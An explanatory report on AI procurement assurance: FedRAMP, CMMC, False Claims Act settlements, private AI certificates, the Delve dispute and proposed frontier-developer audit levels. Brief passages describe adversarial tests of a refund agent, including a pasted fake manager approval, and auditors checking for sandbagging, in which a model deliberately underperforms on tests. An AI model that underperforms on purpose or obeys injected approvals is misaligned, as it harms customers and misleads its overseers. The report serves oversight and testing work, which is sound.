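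The 20x route is built around Key Security Indicators, short statements of results that the provider must achieve. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires the provider to persistently review how well its security training works, for staff in general and for roles such as developers and incident responders. This indicator corresponds to more than a dozen controls in the government's older catalogue.

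A provider can check many indicators automatically. For example, a script might test every hour whether all staff accounts require a second login factor, then publish the result in a format that the agency's software can read. According to AWS, a cloud provider, the second pilot required automated checks for at least 70% of the indicators. The threshold was not 100% because some indicators need human judgment. For the training indicator, a script can record who finished a course, but a person has to judge whether the course was effective.

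The first services in that pilot received authorization on 6 March 2026, and six more providers had it by 27 April. FedRAMP (2026) concluded that providers could fit automated checks into their existing tools and that machine-readable submissions made reviews much faster. However, the pilot was small, and FedRAMP was assessing its own design. The older route remains open for now, so agencies will see both kinds of package.

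The redesign gives reviewers some new work. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* explains that providers now largely define and justify their own security methods. Two Class C services may therefore measure the same indicator differently, and an agency that compares only the results could be misled. The provider is responsible for the accuracy of the whole package, even if a third party prepared some of it.

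Providers also now notify agencies of significant changes, according to the type of change, instead of requesting approval, as FedRAMP explained in a May 2026 preview. This suits routine security updates, which should not wait weeks for approval. It is less suitable for a chatbot that decides claims, so the agency still needs a contractual right to test a new model before the provider switches to it.

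FedRAMP's spring proposal would require a provider that fails to follow the incident procedures to write a corrective plan, and would give it three months to comply. After that, the provider could lose its certification, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP Solicits Public Comment on Overhaul to Incident Communications Procedures*. As in Canada and the EU, a refund would still depend on the agency's contract.

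An AI system sold as a cloud service falls under the same classes as cloud storage. The assessor looks at how the provider protects the service and its data, and the class does not depend on whether the AI's answers are correct. AI products need extra care over scope, because the company selling a chatbot may send each question to another company's model. The agency should ask for a diagram of where the data go and confirm that the certified service includes every system the data pass through.

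### CMMC's three levels

CMMC applies to the contractor's own computer systems. The department sets the level according to the information the contractor will handle. Level 1 covers federal contract information, which is non-public information from ordinary contract work. Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information, such as technical drawings that are sensitive but not secret. Level 3 protects the same kind of information against skilled and persistent attackers, who often work for governments.

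| Level | Requirements | Who assesses, as designed | What buyers may ask for during the suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | The contractor, every year | Self-assessment |
| 2 | 110 | The contractor or an accredited outside firm, depending on the contract | Self-assessment only |
| 3 | The same 110 plus 24 more | The department's own assessment centre, every three years | Nothing at this level |

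The figures for Levels 2 and 3 come from SecurityWeek, and those for Level 1 from SecurityMetrics' *CMMC Basics* (2026). According to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025), a senior company official must also affirm every year that the company still complies, and the company must keep its assessment records for six years.

Level 1 is pass or fail. At Level 2, a contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each unmet requirement, so the score can fall to -203. A contractor with a few gaps can still receive a conditional status if it scores at least 88, but it must close the gaps within 180 days. With narrow exceptions, only one-point items may stay open. A contractor that misses only one five-point requirement therefore scores 105 but still doesn't qualify. This avoids the problem with scored award criteria, where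 a bidder can make up for a missing safeguard by scoring well elsewhere.

Self-assessments can be badly wrong. LOGZONE, a small defence contractor in Alabama, gave itself a perfect 110 in October 2021, but government assessors scored it at -170 in February 2024, according to National Law Review's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act*. A buyer who relied on the 110 would have had no reason to look further. Some of the gap could reflect changes over those two years, and one case is not enough to tell how common such errors are.

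### The suspension of outside assessments

The department introduced CMMC in 2020 with five levels and cut them to three in 2021. After years of rulemaking, it planned to phase the scheme in over three years. Self-assessments began on 10 November 2025. Outside assessments at Level 2 were to follow on 10 November 2026, Level 3 assessments in 2027 and the full scheme in 2028.

On 13 July 2026 the Department of Defense suspended every phase of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme after the first. The department's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* limit buyers to requesting self-assessments and require them to remove stricter requirements from open tenders. Contracting officers must also remove those requirements from existing contracts at the next option or routine modification. The suspension lowered the assurance level but not the control level, because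 contractors must still meet the underlying security standard. The government can still inspect some contractors itself.

The department's main reason was cost. It cited reports that the scheme was driving innovative companies out of defence work, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also criticised the scheme's design, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. She said that "compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment checks only one moment, and that CMMC covered data but not factory machinery, so a manufacturer could pass and still be easy to shut down.

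The department's request for comments drew more than 1,100 responses, and over half of the respondents supported the pause. The assessment firms asked how else the department would prove that contractors follow the rules. They have a financial interest in the answer, but LOGZONE's scores show the question is fair. By late October the department's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps for reform, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

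A small supplier can lose work for lack of a CMMC certificate that the government no longer requests, because some prime contractors still require it. In a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, only 23.3% of prime contractors said they were relaxing the requirements for their subcontractors. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* also reports that 78.2% of respondents were still working towards certification or already had it at Level 2. Redspin, which has its own CMMC assessors, benefits from reports of continued demand, and its respondents may be keener on certification than most contractors.

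### Costs and the shortage of assessors

The department estimated that an outside Level 2 assessment would cost a company about $105,000 to $118,000, according to GovEvents' *Tracking the Rollout of CMMC*. Greenberg Traurig explains that the estimate covers only preparing for the assessment, carrying it out and reporting the result. The department left out the cost of putting the controls in place because it reasoned that contractors already had to have them.

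A small company has to pay all its certification costs at once. Lyndon Lattie, who runs the five-person company SmartCert, told a House subcommittee on 18 November 2026 that he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessor and any fixes needed to pass. That is almost $40,000 per employee. A company with 5,000 employees would pay more in total but could spread the cost over far more contracts.

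The planned deadline also required far more assessors than existed. GovEvents reported in late 2025 that fewer than 100 firms could do the assessments, while as many as 70,000 contractors might need one. At one assessment a week each, 100 firms would have needed more than 13 years to finish. *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026) put the number of companies at about 80,000 and reported that only 1% felt fully prepared.

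Much of this cost depends on how the government labels its information. If an agency marks a whole package of drawings as controlled when only one page is sensitive, every company that handles the package may need Level 2. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a precision manufacturer in Georgia, told the same hearing that this makes it hard to hire specialists such as heat treaters. They need the drawings but may not be able to meet the security requirements, and she cannot black out the sensitive details without removing what they need. According to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, Lattie said the task force had also concluded that clearer marking would do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs.

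### Section 1513 and AI security

Congress has told the department to add AI to this system. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI the department buys. The department must weigh costs against benefits when it tailors the requirements, and the law encourages it to work with companies and universities, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

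Once the framework exists, the department must write it into its contract rules and into CMMC. It will then apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department (Crowell & Moring, *CMMC for AI?*, 2026). A company that trains a model for the department could therefore have to protect the model as well as the documents the company receives.

The suspension complicates this plan, because the department now has to add AI requirements to a scheme it is redesigning. Its July procedures contain nothing on AI, and the account of contractors' continuing duties in Legal 500's November article, *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), covers only the existing security rules. If the new requirements arrive during the suspension, contractors would probably have to assess their own compliance. A department office that buys AI in the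 meantime can write its own terms, since the July procedures still let buyers require additional protections that the law supports.

Congress may also change the instructions. The drafts of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 include provisions on buying AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The House passed its version in July 2026, but Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported in mid-November that the two chambers were still negotiating.

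### Liability for a false statement

During the suspension, the department relies heavily on what contractors say about themselves. The main legal penalty for lying comes from the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company can be liable even if it never checked whether its claim was true. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of any money recovered.

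On 3 November 2026, the contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million, the largest cybersecurity settlement under the act so far. The government alleged that between 2018 and 2024 the companies claimed payment under Army, Missile Defense Agency and NASA contracts knowing they did not meet the security requirements. They allegedly lacked security plans for long periods and kept defence information in a cloud service without checking that the service matched FedRAMP's Moderate level.

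Outside consultants had told the companies in 2018 and again in 2024 that dozens of controls were missing. The government calculated that these findings would have produced scores of -59 and 21 out of 110. According to Legal 500, ILC Astrospace submitted no current score, and ILC Dover's submission did not follow the required method. The companies settled without admitting liability, so no court ruled on the allegations.

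The government based its case on the difference between what the companies' contracts required and what they had in place, and did not allege that anyone had stolen data. The consultants' reports were evidence of what the companies knew. A seller that commissions an audit and then ignores the findings may therefore be worse off than if it had fixed the problems quietly. A buyer can make use of this by requiring the seller to hand over every outside assessment, including unfavourable ones.

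ILC's former director of cybersecurity started the case and will receive $2.35 million. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026) counts 17 settlements under the government's cyber fraud initiative since 2021, 11 of them started by whistleblowers. The act therefore works best when an insider knows about the problem and is willing to risk their career to report it. It is also slow, as the government's allegations went back almost nine years by the time of the settlement.

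The same liability can apply to flaws in a product. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes genetic sequencing machines, settled for $9.8 million over allegations that it sold the government machines with vulnerable software, according to Hogan Lovells' *Recent Developments in FCA Cybersecurity Enforcement for Government Contractors*. An AI seller could face a similar claim if it told a federal agency that its chatbot wrongly refused 2% of eligible claimants when its own tests showed 9%. Any money recovered would go to the government and the whistleblower, and the refused claimants would still need to appeal to get their benefits.

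### What carries over to AI safety

A security certificate does not show whether a model's answers are right, and Congress treated the two subjects separately in the FY2026 NDAA. Section 1513 covers security, while section 1533 creates a team to develop a standard way to assess the department's AI models, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*.

An attacker who tampers with a model's training data or instructions can change its answers, so a buyer of a high-impact system should ask for good security as well as good test results.

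A fixed list of security requirements can serve thousands of suppliers because it covers things every customer wants, such as a second login factor on staff accounts. This approach only partly suits AI systems. When a system handles benefit claims, for example, the right answer depends on the benefit's rules, the year and the claimant's documents. An AI certification scheme could still standardise the test method and let each buyer set its own error limits.

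FedRAMP's live evidence is probably the most useful idea to borrow. After every update, the seller could run the benefits chatbot on a set of closed claims and automatically send the agency the version number and error rates. A script can read a security setting directly, but to mark the chatbot's answers it needs a key written by experienced officers. The officers would have to revise the key whenever the benefit rules changed and replace the test cases once the seller had seen them.

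An agency would need to be more careful about copying CMMC's rule that gives suppliers 180 days to meet outstanding requirements. A security gap may do no harm before the supplier closes it, because an attacker has to find it first, but a fault in the chatbot harms people from the start. If the chatbot handles 3,000 claims a week and wrongly refuses an extra 1% of them, it will wrongly turn down about 770 more people over the 180 days. An agency could let a seller finish its training manuals after launch, but the seller should meet the limit on wrongful refusals before launch.

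A new scheme would also need enough assessors before making outside assessment compulsory. It could start with the few uses that determine people's income or liberty, and add others as more assessors qualify. An agency that called all its chatbots high-impact would repeat the department's mistake with its drawings.

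## Private buyers: certificates for AI management and AI agents

Private companies often rely on certificates and reports that the seller already holds, because no directive or White House memorandum tells them how to buy AI. For example, an online retailer might want an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by operating other software) to handle complaints and issue refunds of up to $200. The seller's website might display five logos: SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001, STAR for AI, HITRUST and AIUC-1.

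| Scheme | What it covers | Who examines it, and how | Usual renewal | What the buyer can usually see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Selected controls at a service company | An accounting firm checks their design on one date | None; buyers expect a Type II report next | The full report, under a confidentiality agreement |
| SOC 2 Type II | Selected controls at a service company | An accounting firm also tests whether they worked over several months | Yearly | The full report, under a confidentiality agreement |
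| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | A certification body audits procedures and records | Three years, with yearly checks | The certificate and its scope; more on request |
| STAR for AI Level 1 | Controls for an AI service | The seller answers a questionnaire | Yearly | An entry in a public registry |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | Controls for an AI service | An outside auditor, plus the questionnaire | As for the underlying audit | An entry in a public registry |
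| HITRUST ai1 and ai2 | Security of a deployed AI system | An outside assessor tests the controls | One year for ai1, two for ai2 | The certification letter; the report on request |
| AIUC-1 | A particular AI agent | An auditor reviews the controls, and testers attack the agent | Yearly, with tests every quarter | The certificate; audit and test results on request |

None of these schemes measures impact. The seller chooses which certificate to seek, and an agent that only gives delivery times could have the same certificate as one that issues refunds. The retailer therefore has to decide for itself how much a wrong refund or refusal would matter before it looks at the certificates.

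### SOC 2: design and operation

SOC 2, the oldest of the five, comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. It leads to a report rather than a certificate. In the report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on the controls that a service company uses to protect its customers' data and keep its systems running. Every report covers security, and the company may add availability, confidentiality, privacy or "processing integrity" (whether a system processes data completely and accurately).

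Suppose the seller has a rule that a second engineer must approve every change to the refund logic. For a Type I report, the auditor checks that on 1 June the rule exists and would catch unapproved changes if people followed it. For a Type II report covering January to June, the auditor might check 25 of the 180 changes made in those months for approvals. If two approvals are missing, the report lists them as exceptions, even if the auditor's overall opinion is favourable. The retailer should therefore read the test results as well as the opinion at the front.

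A new seller may have only a Type I report because it has not operated long enough to get a Type II report. The retailer could accept the Type I report and require a Type II within a year.

Corporate Compliance Insights describes a clean Type II report as confirmation that particular controls worked during a set window, not a guarantee of security. The report also shows little about the agent's decisions, because two engineers can properly approve a change that makes the agent refuse valid refunds.

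### ISO/IEC 42001: how a company manages AI

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements, without levels, for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its work with AI. ISO (2023) intends it for organisations that provide or use AI, so both the retailer and the seller could seek the certificate.

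The certifier's auditors read policies and risk assessments, interview staff and check records to see whether the company follows its own procedures. They could finish without testing the refund agent on a single complaint. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the standard provides a way to manage AI across an organisation rather than examining the details of specific applications. If the seller found that its agent refuses 4% of valid refund requests, recorded the risk and had a manager accept it, that could satisfy the auditors even if the retailer would never accept such an error rate.

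The certificate is still useful because a test of the agent may be out of date after the next release, whereas a certified company should have a procedure for assessing each release before customers get it. The retailer can ask for the refund agent's risk assessment and the records of its last update, which a company that runs its management system properly will already have.

Under clause 4.3 of ISO's *Information technology* (2023), the company also decides which parts of its business the management system covers. It could certify a research team in London and leave out the team in Dublin that runs the refund agent. The retailer should compare the scope on the certificate with the office and product in the contract. It should also ask for the "statement of applicability", in which the company lists the controls it uses and explains why it left others out.

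The quality of a certificate depends on the certifier. In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which builds on the general rules for certifying management systems by adding requirements for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) refers to the need for specific competence criteria because this certification market is new. An auditor with twenty years of factory experience may know how to check a procedure but not how to judge whether a model's test data resemble real complaints.

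Certificates issued before July 2025 predate these rules, and some could run until mid-2028. The retailer should therefore ask whether a national accreditation body, which supervises certifiers, has since assessed the certifier against ISO/IEC 42006.

### STAR for AI and HITRUST: security grades

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, launched STAR for AI in October 2025 as an extension of its registry for cloud services. The requirements for STAR for AI come from the AI Controls Matrix. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026), the latest version of the matrix contains 247 control objectives in 18 areas of security.

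At Level 1, the seller fills in a questionnaire on how its AI service meets these objectives. Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes the registry as the public record, so the retailer can compare sellers' entries before contacting them.

The seller can also submit its answers to Valid-AI-ted, an automated scoring tool, to earn a badge. The tool can detect vague or missing answers, but it cannot verify from the questionnaire that the seller does what it wrote, so a Level 1 badge is still attestation.

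Level 2 adds an outside audit. The first version, from November 2025, was based on ISO/IEC 42001. Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* now lists four routes: ISO/IEC 42001, the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, both together, or SOC 2. Each also requires a questionnaire that has gone through the scoring tool. A seller at Level 2 may therefore never have had an audit of how it manages AI, so the retailer should ask which route the seller took and read the underlying certificate or report.

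The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) describes the first version of Level 2 as a response to an immediate need while the industry learns more about AI risks and develops new ways to assess them.

HITRUST, which began with the protection of health data, certifies the security of deployed AI systems. Sellers add the AI assessment to one of HITRUST's general security assessments (HITRUST, *HAA 2024-008*, 2024). They can add ai1 to either of the two lighter assessments, e1 and i1, or ai2 to the more rigorous r2. The AI certificate lasts as long as the assessment it accompanies, according to *Building Trust in AI* by Tevora, a consultancy.

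The number of AI requirements depends on the system, up to a maximum of 44 according to HITRUST's *Key aspects of this assessment and certification at a glance*. The requirements cover the model, the platform it runs on and any specialised computing equipment. They include identifying threats and evaluating security, for example by red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Generative models, predictive models and older rule-based systems can all qualify.

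A system can earn an ai2 certificate despite a very low score on an important requirement. HITRUST (2024) requires only that each area of security in the r2 assessment, with the AI requirements included, average at least 62. If four of an area's five requirements score 75 and the fifth, on protecting the agent from manipulated instructions, scores 10, the area still averages exactly 62. CMMC's scoring rules largely prevent this. The retailer should ask for the scores on individual requirements and the plans to correct weak ones.

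HITRUST states that its certificate covers security but not other subjects such as AI privacy, ethics and transparency. The certificate also excludes risks that arise simply because a company's staff use AI.

### AIUC-1: tests of an agent, with insurance

AIUC-1 comes closest to what the retailer wants to know because it applies to a particular agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, created the standard. It covers data privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Sensiba, an audit firm that offers the certification, says the process starts with defining the agent and reviewing its architecture.

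BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes a structured audit combined with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent fail. For the refund agent, a tester might claim that a parcel never arrived, then paste in a fake message from a manager approving the refund. Another might ask for someone else's order history. The tests repeat every quarter, but the certificate reflects only the yearly audit, so the retailer should request the latest quarterly results. Documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and effects on society.

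*ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment* reports that the certificate made the company's AI voice agents eligible for insurance that covers their actions, and that earning it required more than 5,000 adversarial simulations. A buyer also needs to know how many simulations the agent failed, how serious the failures were, and whether any of the simulations tested the task the buyer needs the agent for. An agent could resist 5,000 attempts to extract customer data without anyone testing whether it applies a refund policy correctly.

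AIUC's founders argue that insurance can improve standards. In an interview with Fortune (2025), co-founder Rune Kvist pointed out that independent bodies, rather than Toyota, crash-test cars. Fortune also recounts how car insurers built crash-test standards and how a laboratory for testing electrical appliances grew out of the insurance industry. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes loses money if the tests are too easy, so it has more reason to be strict than a certifier paid only by the seller.

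This incentive works only for losses that the insurer has to pay. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month and wrongly refuses 5% of them, at an average of $40 each. Customers lose $20,000 a month, but hardly anyone will sue over $40, so the insurer may never receive a claim. A single leak of payment data could cost the insurer far more. It would therefore have a much stronger reason to test for leaks than for small, frequent errors. AIUC also benefits when more companies adopt its standard, which gives it a reason to make the tests easier if sellers find them too hard.

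The retailer should read the insurance policy separately from the certificate. It needs to know who holds the policy, whether the insurer would pay the retailer or only the seller, and which actions and amounts the policy excludes. Insurance can compensate for some failures, but the retailer will still have to deal with angry customers.

### Reading a certificate

A certificate can be narrow in scope. HITRUST's (2023) certification letter for SoftLayer, an IBM company, listed individual data centres, including one in Chantilly and several in Ashburn, Virginia. A customer whose data went to an unlisted centre could not rely on the letter. The certification was valid for two years on certain conditions, one of which concerned reportable data breaches. If SoftLayer failed to meet a condition, HITRUST would investigate and could revoke the certificate.

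Now suppose that in November 2026 the retailer receives this certificate for the refund agent:

- **Scope:** Refund Agent 3.2, English text chat, hosted in Frankfurt
- **Exclusions:** the language model supplier's own operations, and connections to customers' payment systems
- **Dates:** tested 2 to 20 March 2026; issued 10 April 2026; valid until 9 April 2027

The retailer wants to use the agent in English and Spanish and connect it to its payment system. The seller is offering version 3.4, which came out in October and runs on a new language model.

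The scope covers the English chat but not the Spanish one. An agent that follows the refund policy in English may misunderstand the same complaint in Spanish, so the retailer needs a separate test in Spanish.

The exclusions matter more. The auditor understandably did not examine the connection through which the agent would pay out money, since every customer has a different payment system. So nobody has checked whether the $200 limit works in the retailer's own setup. The retailer could put the limit in its payment software, where the agent cannot change it, and then test it by trying to get the agent to pay $201.

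The certificate is valid for another five months, but the tests are eight months old and were run on version 3.2. Some of the audit's findings, such as how the seller controls staff access, probably still apply to version 3.4. The adversarial test results may not, because the new language model could respond differently to every test.

The seller may offer its September retest as more recent evidence, but that test predates version 3.4. The retailer could ask for the December retest before launch, or commission its own test of version 3.4 now. It should also get a list of changes since version 3.2.

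Buyers can read other documents the same way, with small adjustments. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, an article by lawyers, advises readers of SOC 2 reports to check which services the report excludes, when the testing was done and what has changed since. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally has no product version to check.

### The dispute over Delve

Reading a report carefully is of little use if nobody did the work it describes. In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to be a former client accused Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits, of faking compliance. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that the company produced false evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for audit firms that simply approved them, and skipped major requirements.

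Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that three clients, Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, announced moves to rival platforms. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). These reactions show that the allegations worried people with a stake in the company, but they do not prove that the allegations are true.

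Delve denied the allegations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company said that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the reports. It attributed the similar wording to common standards and auditors' templates, and said its pre-filled board minutes were starting points that customers had to complete.

Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later apologised to customers. Kaushik wrote in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve removed some audit firms from its network, stopped automation that interacted with audits, and offered active customers free re-audits. Kaushik also claimed that an attacker had bought the service under false pretences, stolen company data and used it in a smear campaign.

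The theft, if it happened, would not show whether the reports were sound. Delve's changes suggest that some of its auditors were not good enough, which is a much smaller admission than fabrication. By Delve's own account, customers received a draft report to edit before the auditors tested the controls. The most important question is whether those drafts already said the controls worked. An auditor can describe a company's systems before testing them, but cannot honestly conclude that a control worked. An investigator would need the dated drafts and the auditors' working papers to find out.

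Delve claimed to have more than 1,700 customers, so many buyers may have relied on reports prepared with its software. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be held liable and have to answer to regulators.

A buyer without audit expertise can still look up the accounting firm's licence, ask the firm directly whether it issued the report, and find out who chose and paid it. The lawyers writing on Mondaq also suggest questioning results that look too good, such as zero incidents across dozens of organisations. For an important purchase, the retailer could pick ten changes to the refund logic and ask to see the approvals, which a seller with a genuine Type II report should be able to find in an afternoon.

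### Conditions, points and preferences

Unlike public buyers in the EU and UK, a private company can usually insist on one brand of certificate. But if the retailer insists on AIUC-1, it will rule out any seller that has commissioned better tests instead of getting that certificate. It would be more sensible to require an independent test of the current version on refund requests, which the seller could prove with AIUC-1 or other evidence.

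The retailer might instead give five points out of 100 for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, since it shows some discipline in managing AI. It should not add points for every certification, because the same audit can support several. For example, a seller can use its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to reach STAR for AI Level 2, and would then earn points twice for largely the same work.

A preference is weaker than a condition and does not need a score. The retailer could choose the certified agent if two offers are otherwise equally good. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, sets preferences for state bodies that intend to use "high-impact" AI, which can significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in areas such as health care, hiring and lending. Under Article 30, these bodies must give priority consideration to products whose safety and reliability have been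 verified or certified. Article 35 gives similar priority to products that have been assessed for their impact on basic rights.

Neither article specifies how much weight to give this priority, so a state body can still choose an uncertified product. Article 35 also rewards a seller for having an assessment done, regardless of the findings. A buyer who adopts this approach should read the findings before favoring the product.

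Whichever role the certificate plays, the contract should cover what happens if it stops being valid after signing. The retailer can require the seller to report within a few days if a certificate lapses or its issuer suspends or revokes it. The seller should then have to pay for a new independent examination by a set date. The retailer should be able to switch off refunds in the meantime and terminate the contract if the seller misses the date. Without these terms, the retailer could still have to pay for the agent after the issuer withdrew the certificate.

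## Frontier AI developers: audits at four assurance levels

The certificate for the retailer's refund agent did not cover the company that supplied its language model. Many AI products have a similar gap, because small firms build them on models from much larger developers and have little say over how those developers work. If someone tampers with a developer's model, every product built on it may go wrong.

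In January 2026 a new non-profit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposed that independent auditors examine frontier developers at four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that he wrote the proposal with co-authors at dozens of organisations. He was previously OpenAI's policy chief (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). AVERI wants auditors to use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards.

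The levels measure how confident an auditor is in its findings, not how safe the developer is. An AAL-3 audit could conclude, with high confidence, that a developer's safeguards are very poor. A buyer told that a model's maker "has an AAL-3 audit" therefore has to read the conclusion to learn what the auditor found. Published conclusions will probably tend to be favourable, because the developer gets a chance to fix problems before publication.

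### What each level adds

The group recommends assurance levels instead of assigning them by questionnaire. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Beyond that, the choice depends on weighing the cost of a deeper audit against the consequences of a wrong finding.

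| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months, at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access to systems | Black-box | Grey-box, with samples of training and test logs | White-box, with training data and detailed logs | Also tamper-evident records across the infrastructure |
| Access to the company | Written statements, organisation chart, key staff | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents, staff in several departments | Any system, process or decision | Also inspections at short notice |
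| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Possible already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

With black-box access, auditors can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. With white-box access, they can also examine its weights and internal workings. Grey-box access falls in between. The group gave its cost figures "with very high uncertainty". For its last two dates, it assumed that large investments would begin soon. It considered AAL-4 infeasible at the time.

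At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, do some red teaming, read what the developer gives them and interview key staff. They might conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They take most of the developer's statements at face value, and they could miss a capability that takes skill to draw out, a system the developer didn't mention, or a policy that staff ignore.

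At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the developer's own tests, compare decision records with written policy, and look for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They also check that the model they examined is the one the developer has deployed. They might report, for example, that they reproduced the developer's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. Auditors at this level can catch a developer that reports only its best results, but they can miss long-running concealment and problems in anything they did not sample.

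AAL-3 auditors may examine any area that concerns them. They follow major decisions as the developer makes them and use automated monitoring to look for undisclosed training runs. They could then state that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed size. The developer could still fool them by compromising the monitoring equipment or colluding with others.

At AAL-4, auditors assume that the developer is well funded and trying to cheat. Several separately chosen teams make unannounced inspections, offer rewards to whistleblowers and take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering. They might confirm from hardware records that the developer has kept to limits on training for dangerous capabilities. They could still miss a completely new evasion technique or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. The group based this level on arms control and thinks it might one day help verify an agreement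 between the United States and China, so it goes well beyond what an ordinary buyer needs.

The biggest difference for a buyer is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Audits at the two lower levels can find mistakes and carelessness but are less likely to uncover fraud. They would be of limited help to a buyer worried about fabricated evidence like that alleged in the Delve dispute.

The costs also rule out an audit for a single ordinary purchase. An agency with a $400,000 chatbot contract could not sensibly pay $1 million to audit the company behind the model. If 500 customers relied on the same audit, it would cost $2,000 per customer.

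### The second level in practice

AAL-1 resembles work that evaluators had done before the proposal. For example, METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by two Claude models. METR also read an unredacted version of a related document, so it could comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

No auditor appears to have published an AAL-2 audit by November 2026, although the group had hoped the level would be ready by the middle of the year. The closest development came in September, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to "embed" independent evaluators in their companies with employee-like privileges. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic then worked with the consultancy Accenture to set up an evaluation practice,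 and that there were early tensions over what evaluators may publish.

Embedded evaluators could end up with more access than AAL-2 requires, but for their work to count as an audit, they would still have to reproduce the developer's tests, interview staff in several departments, check the deployed model and report what they found. A buyer can ask whether they did each of these things, whatever the developer calls the arrangement.

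### Who pays and who chooses

The developer usually chooses its evaluator and often pays for the work. This gives the evaluator a reason to be lenient even when its fee does not depend on the result, because it could lose the next contract or access to the next model if its report is harsh. Many evaluators work for free or rely on donations, so they don't need the developer's fees, but they still need it to grant them access.

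The group's independence rules get stricter as the level rises. AAL-1 requires ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds cooling-off periods for people who move between the developer and the auditor, and requires the auditor to have several sources of income. AAL-3 requires funding from someone other than the developer.

The income rule is hard to apply in such a small market. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor whose only clients were six frontier developers paying equal fees would get almost 17% of its fees from each, exceeding both limits. The group suggests that frontier AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other clients. Staffing is also difficult because many experts own shares in the companies they understand best. The group would bar lead auditors from owning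 shares in the developer and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

The group lists insurers, regulators, an industry levy and business customers as other possible payers, but does not choose between them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help to start. A fund would make an auditor's income depend less on any one developer's approval. But if developers controlled the fund, they could still collectively favour lenient auditors, so someone outside the industry would have to award the work.

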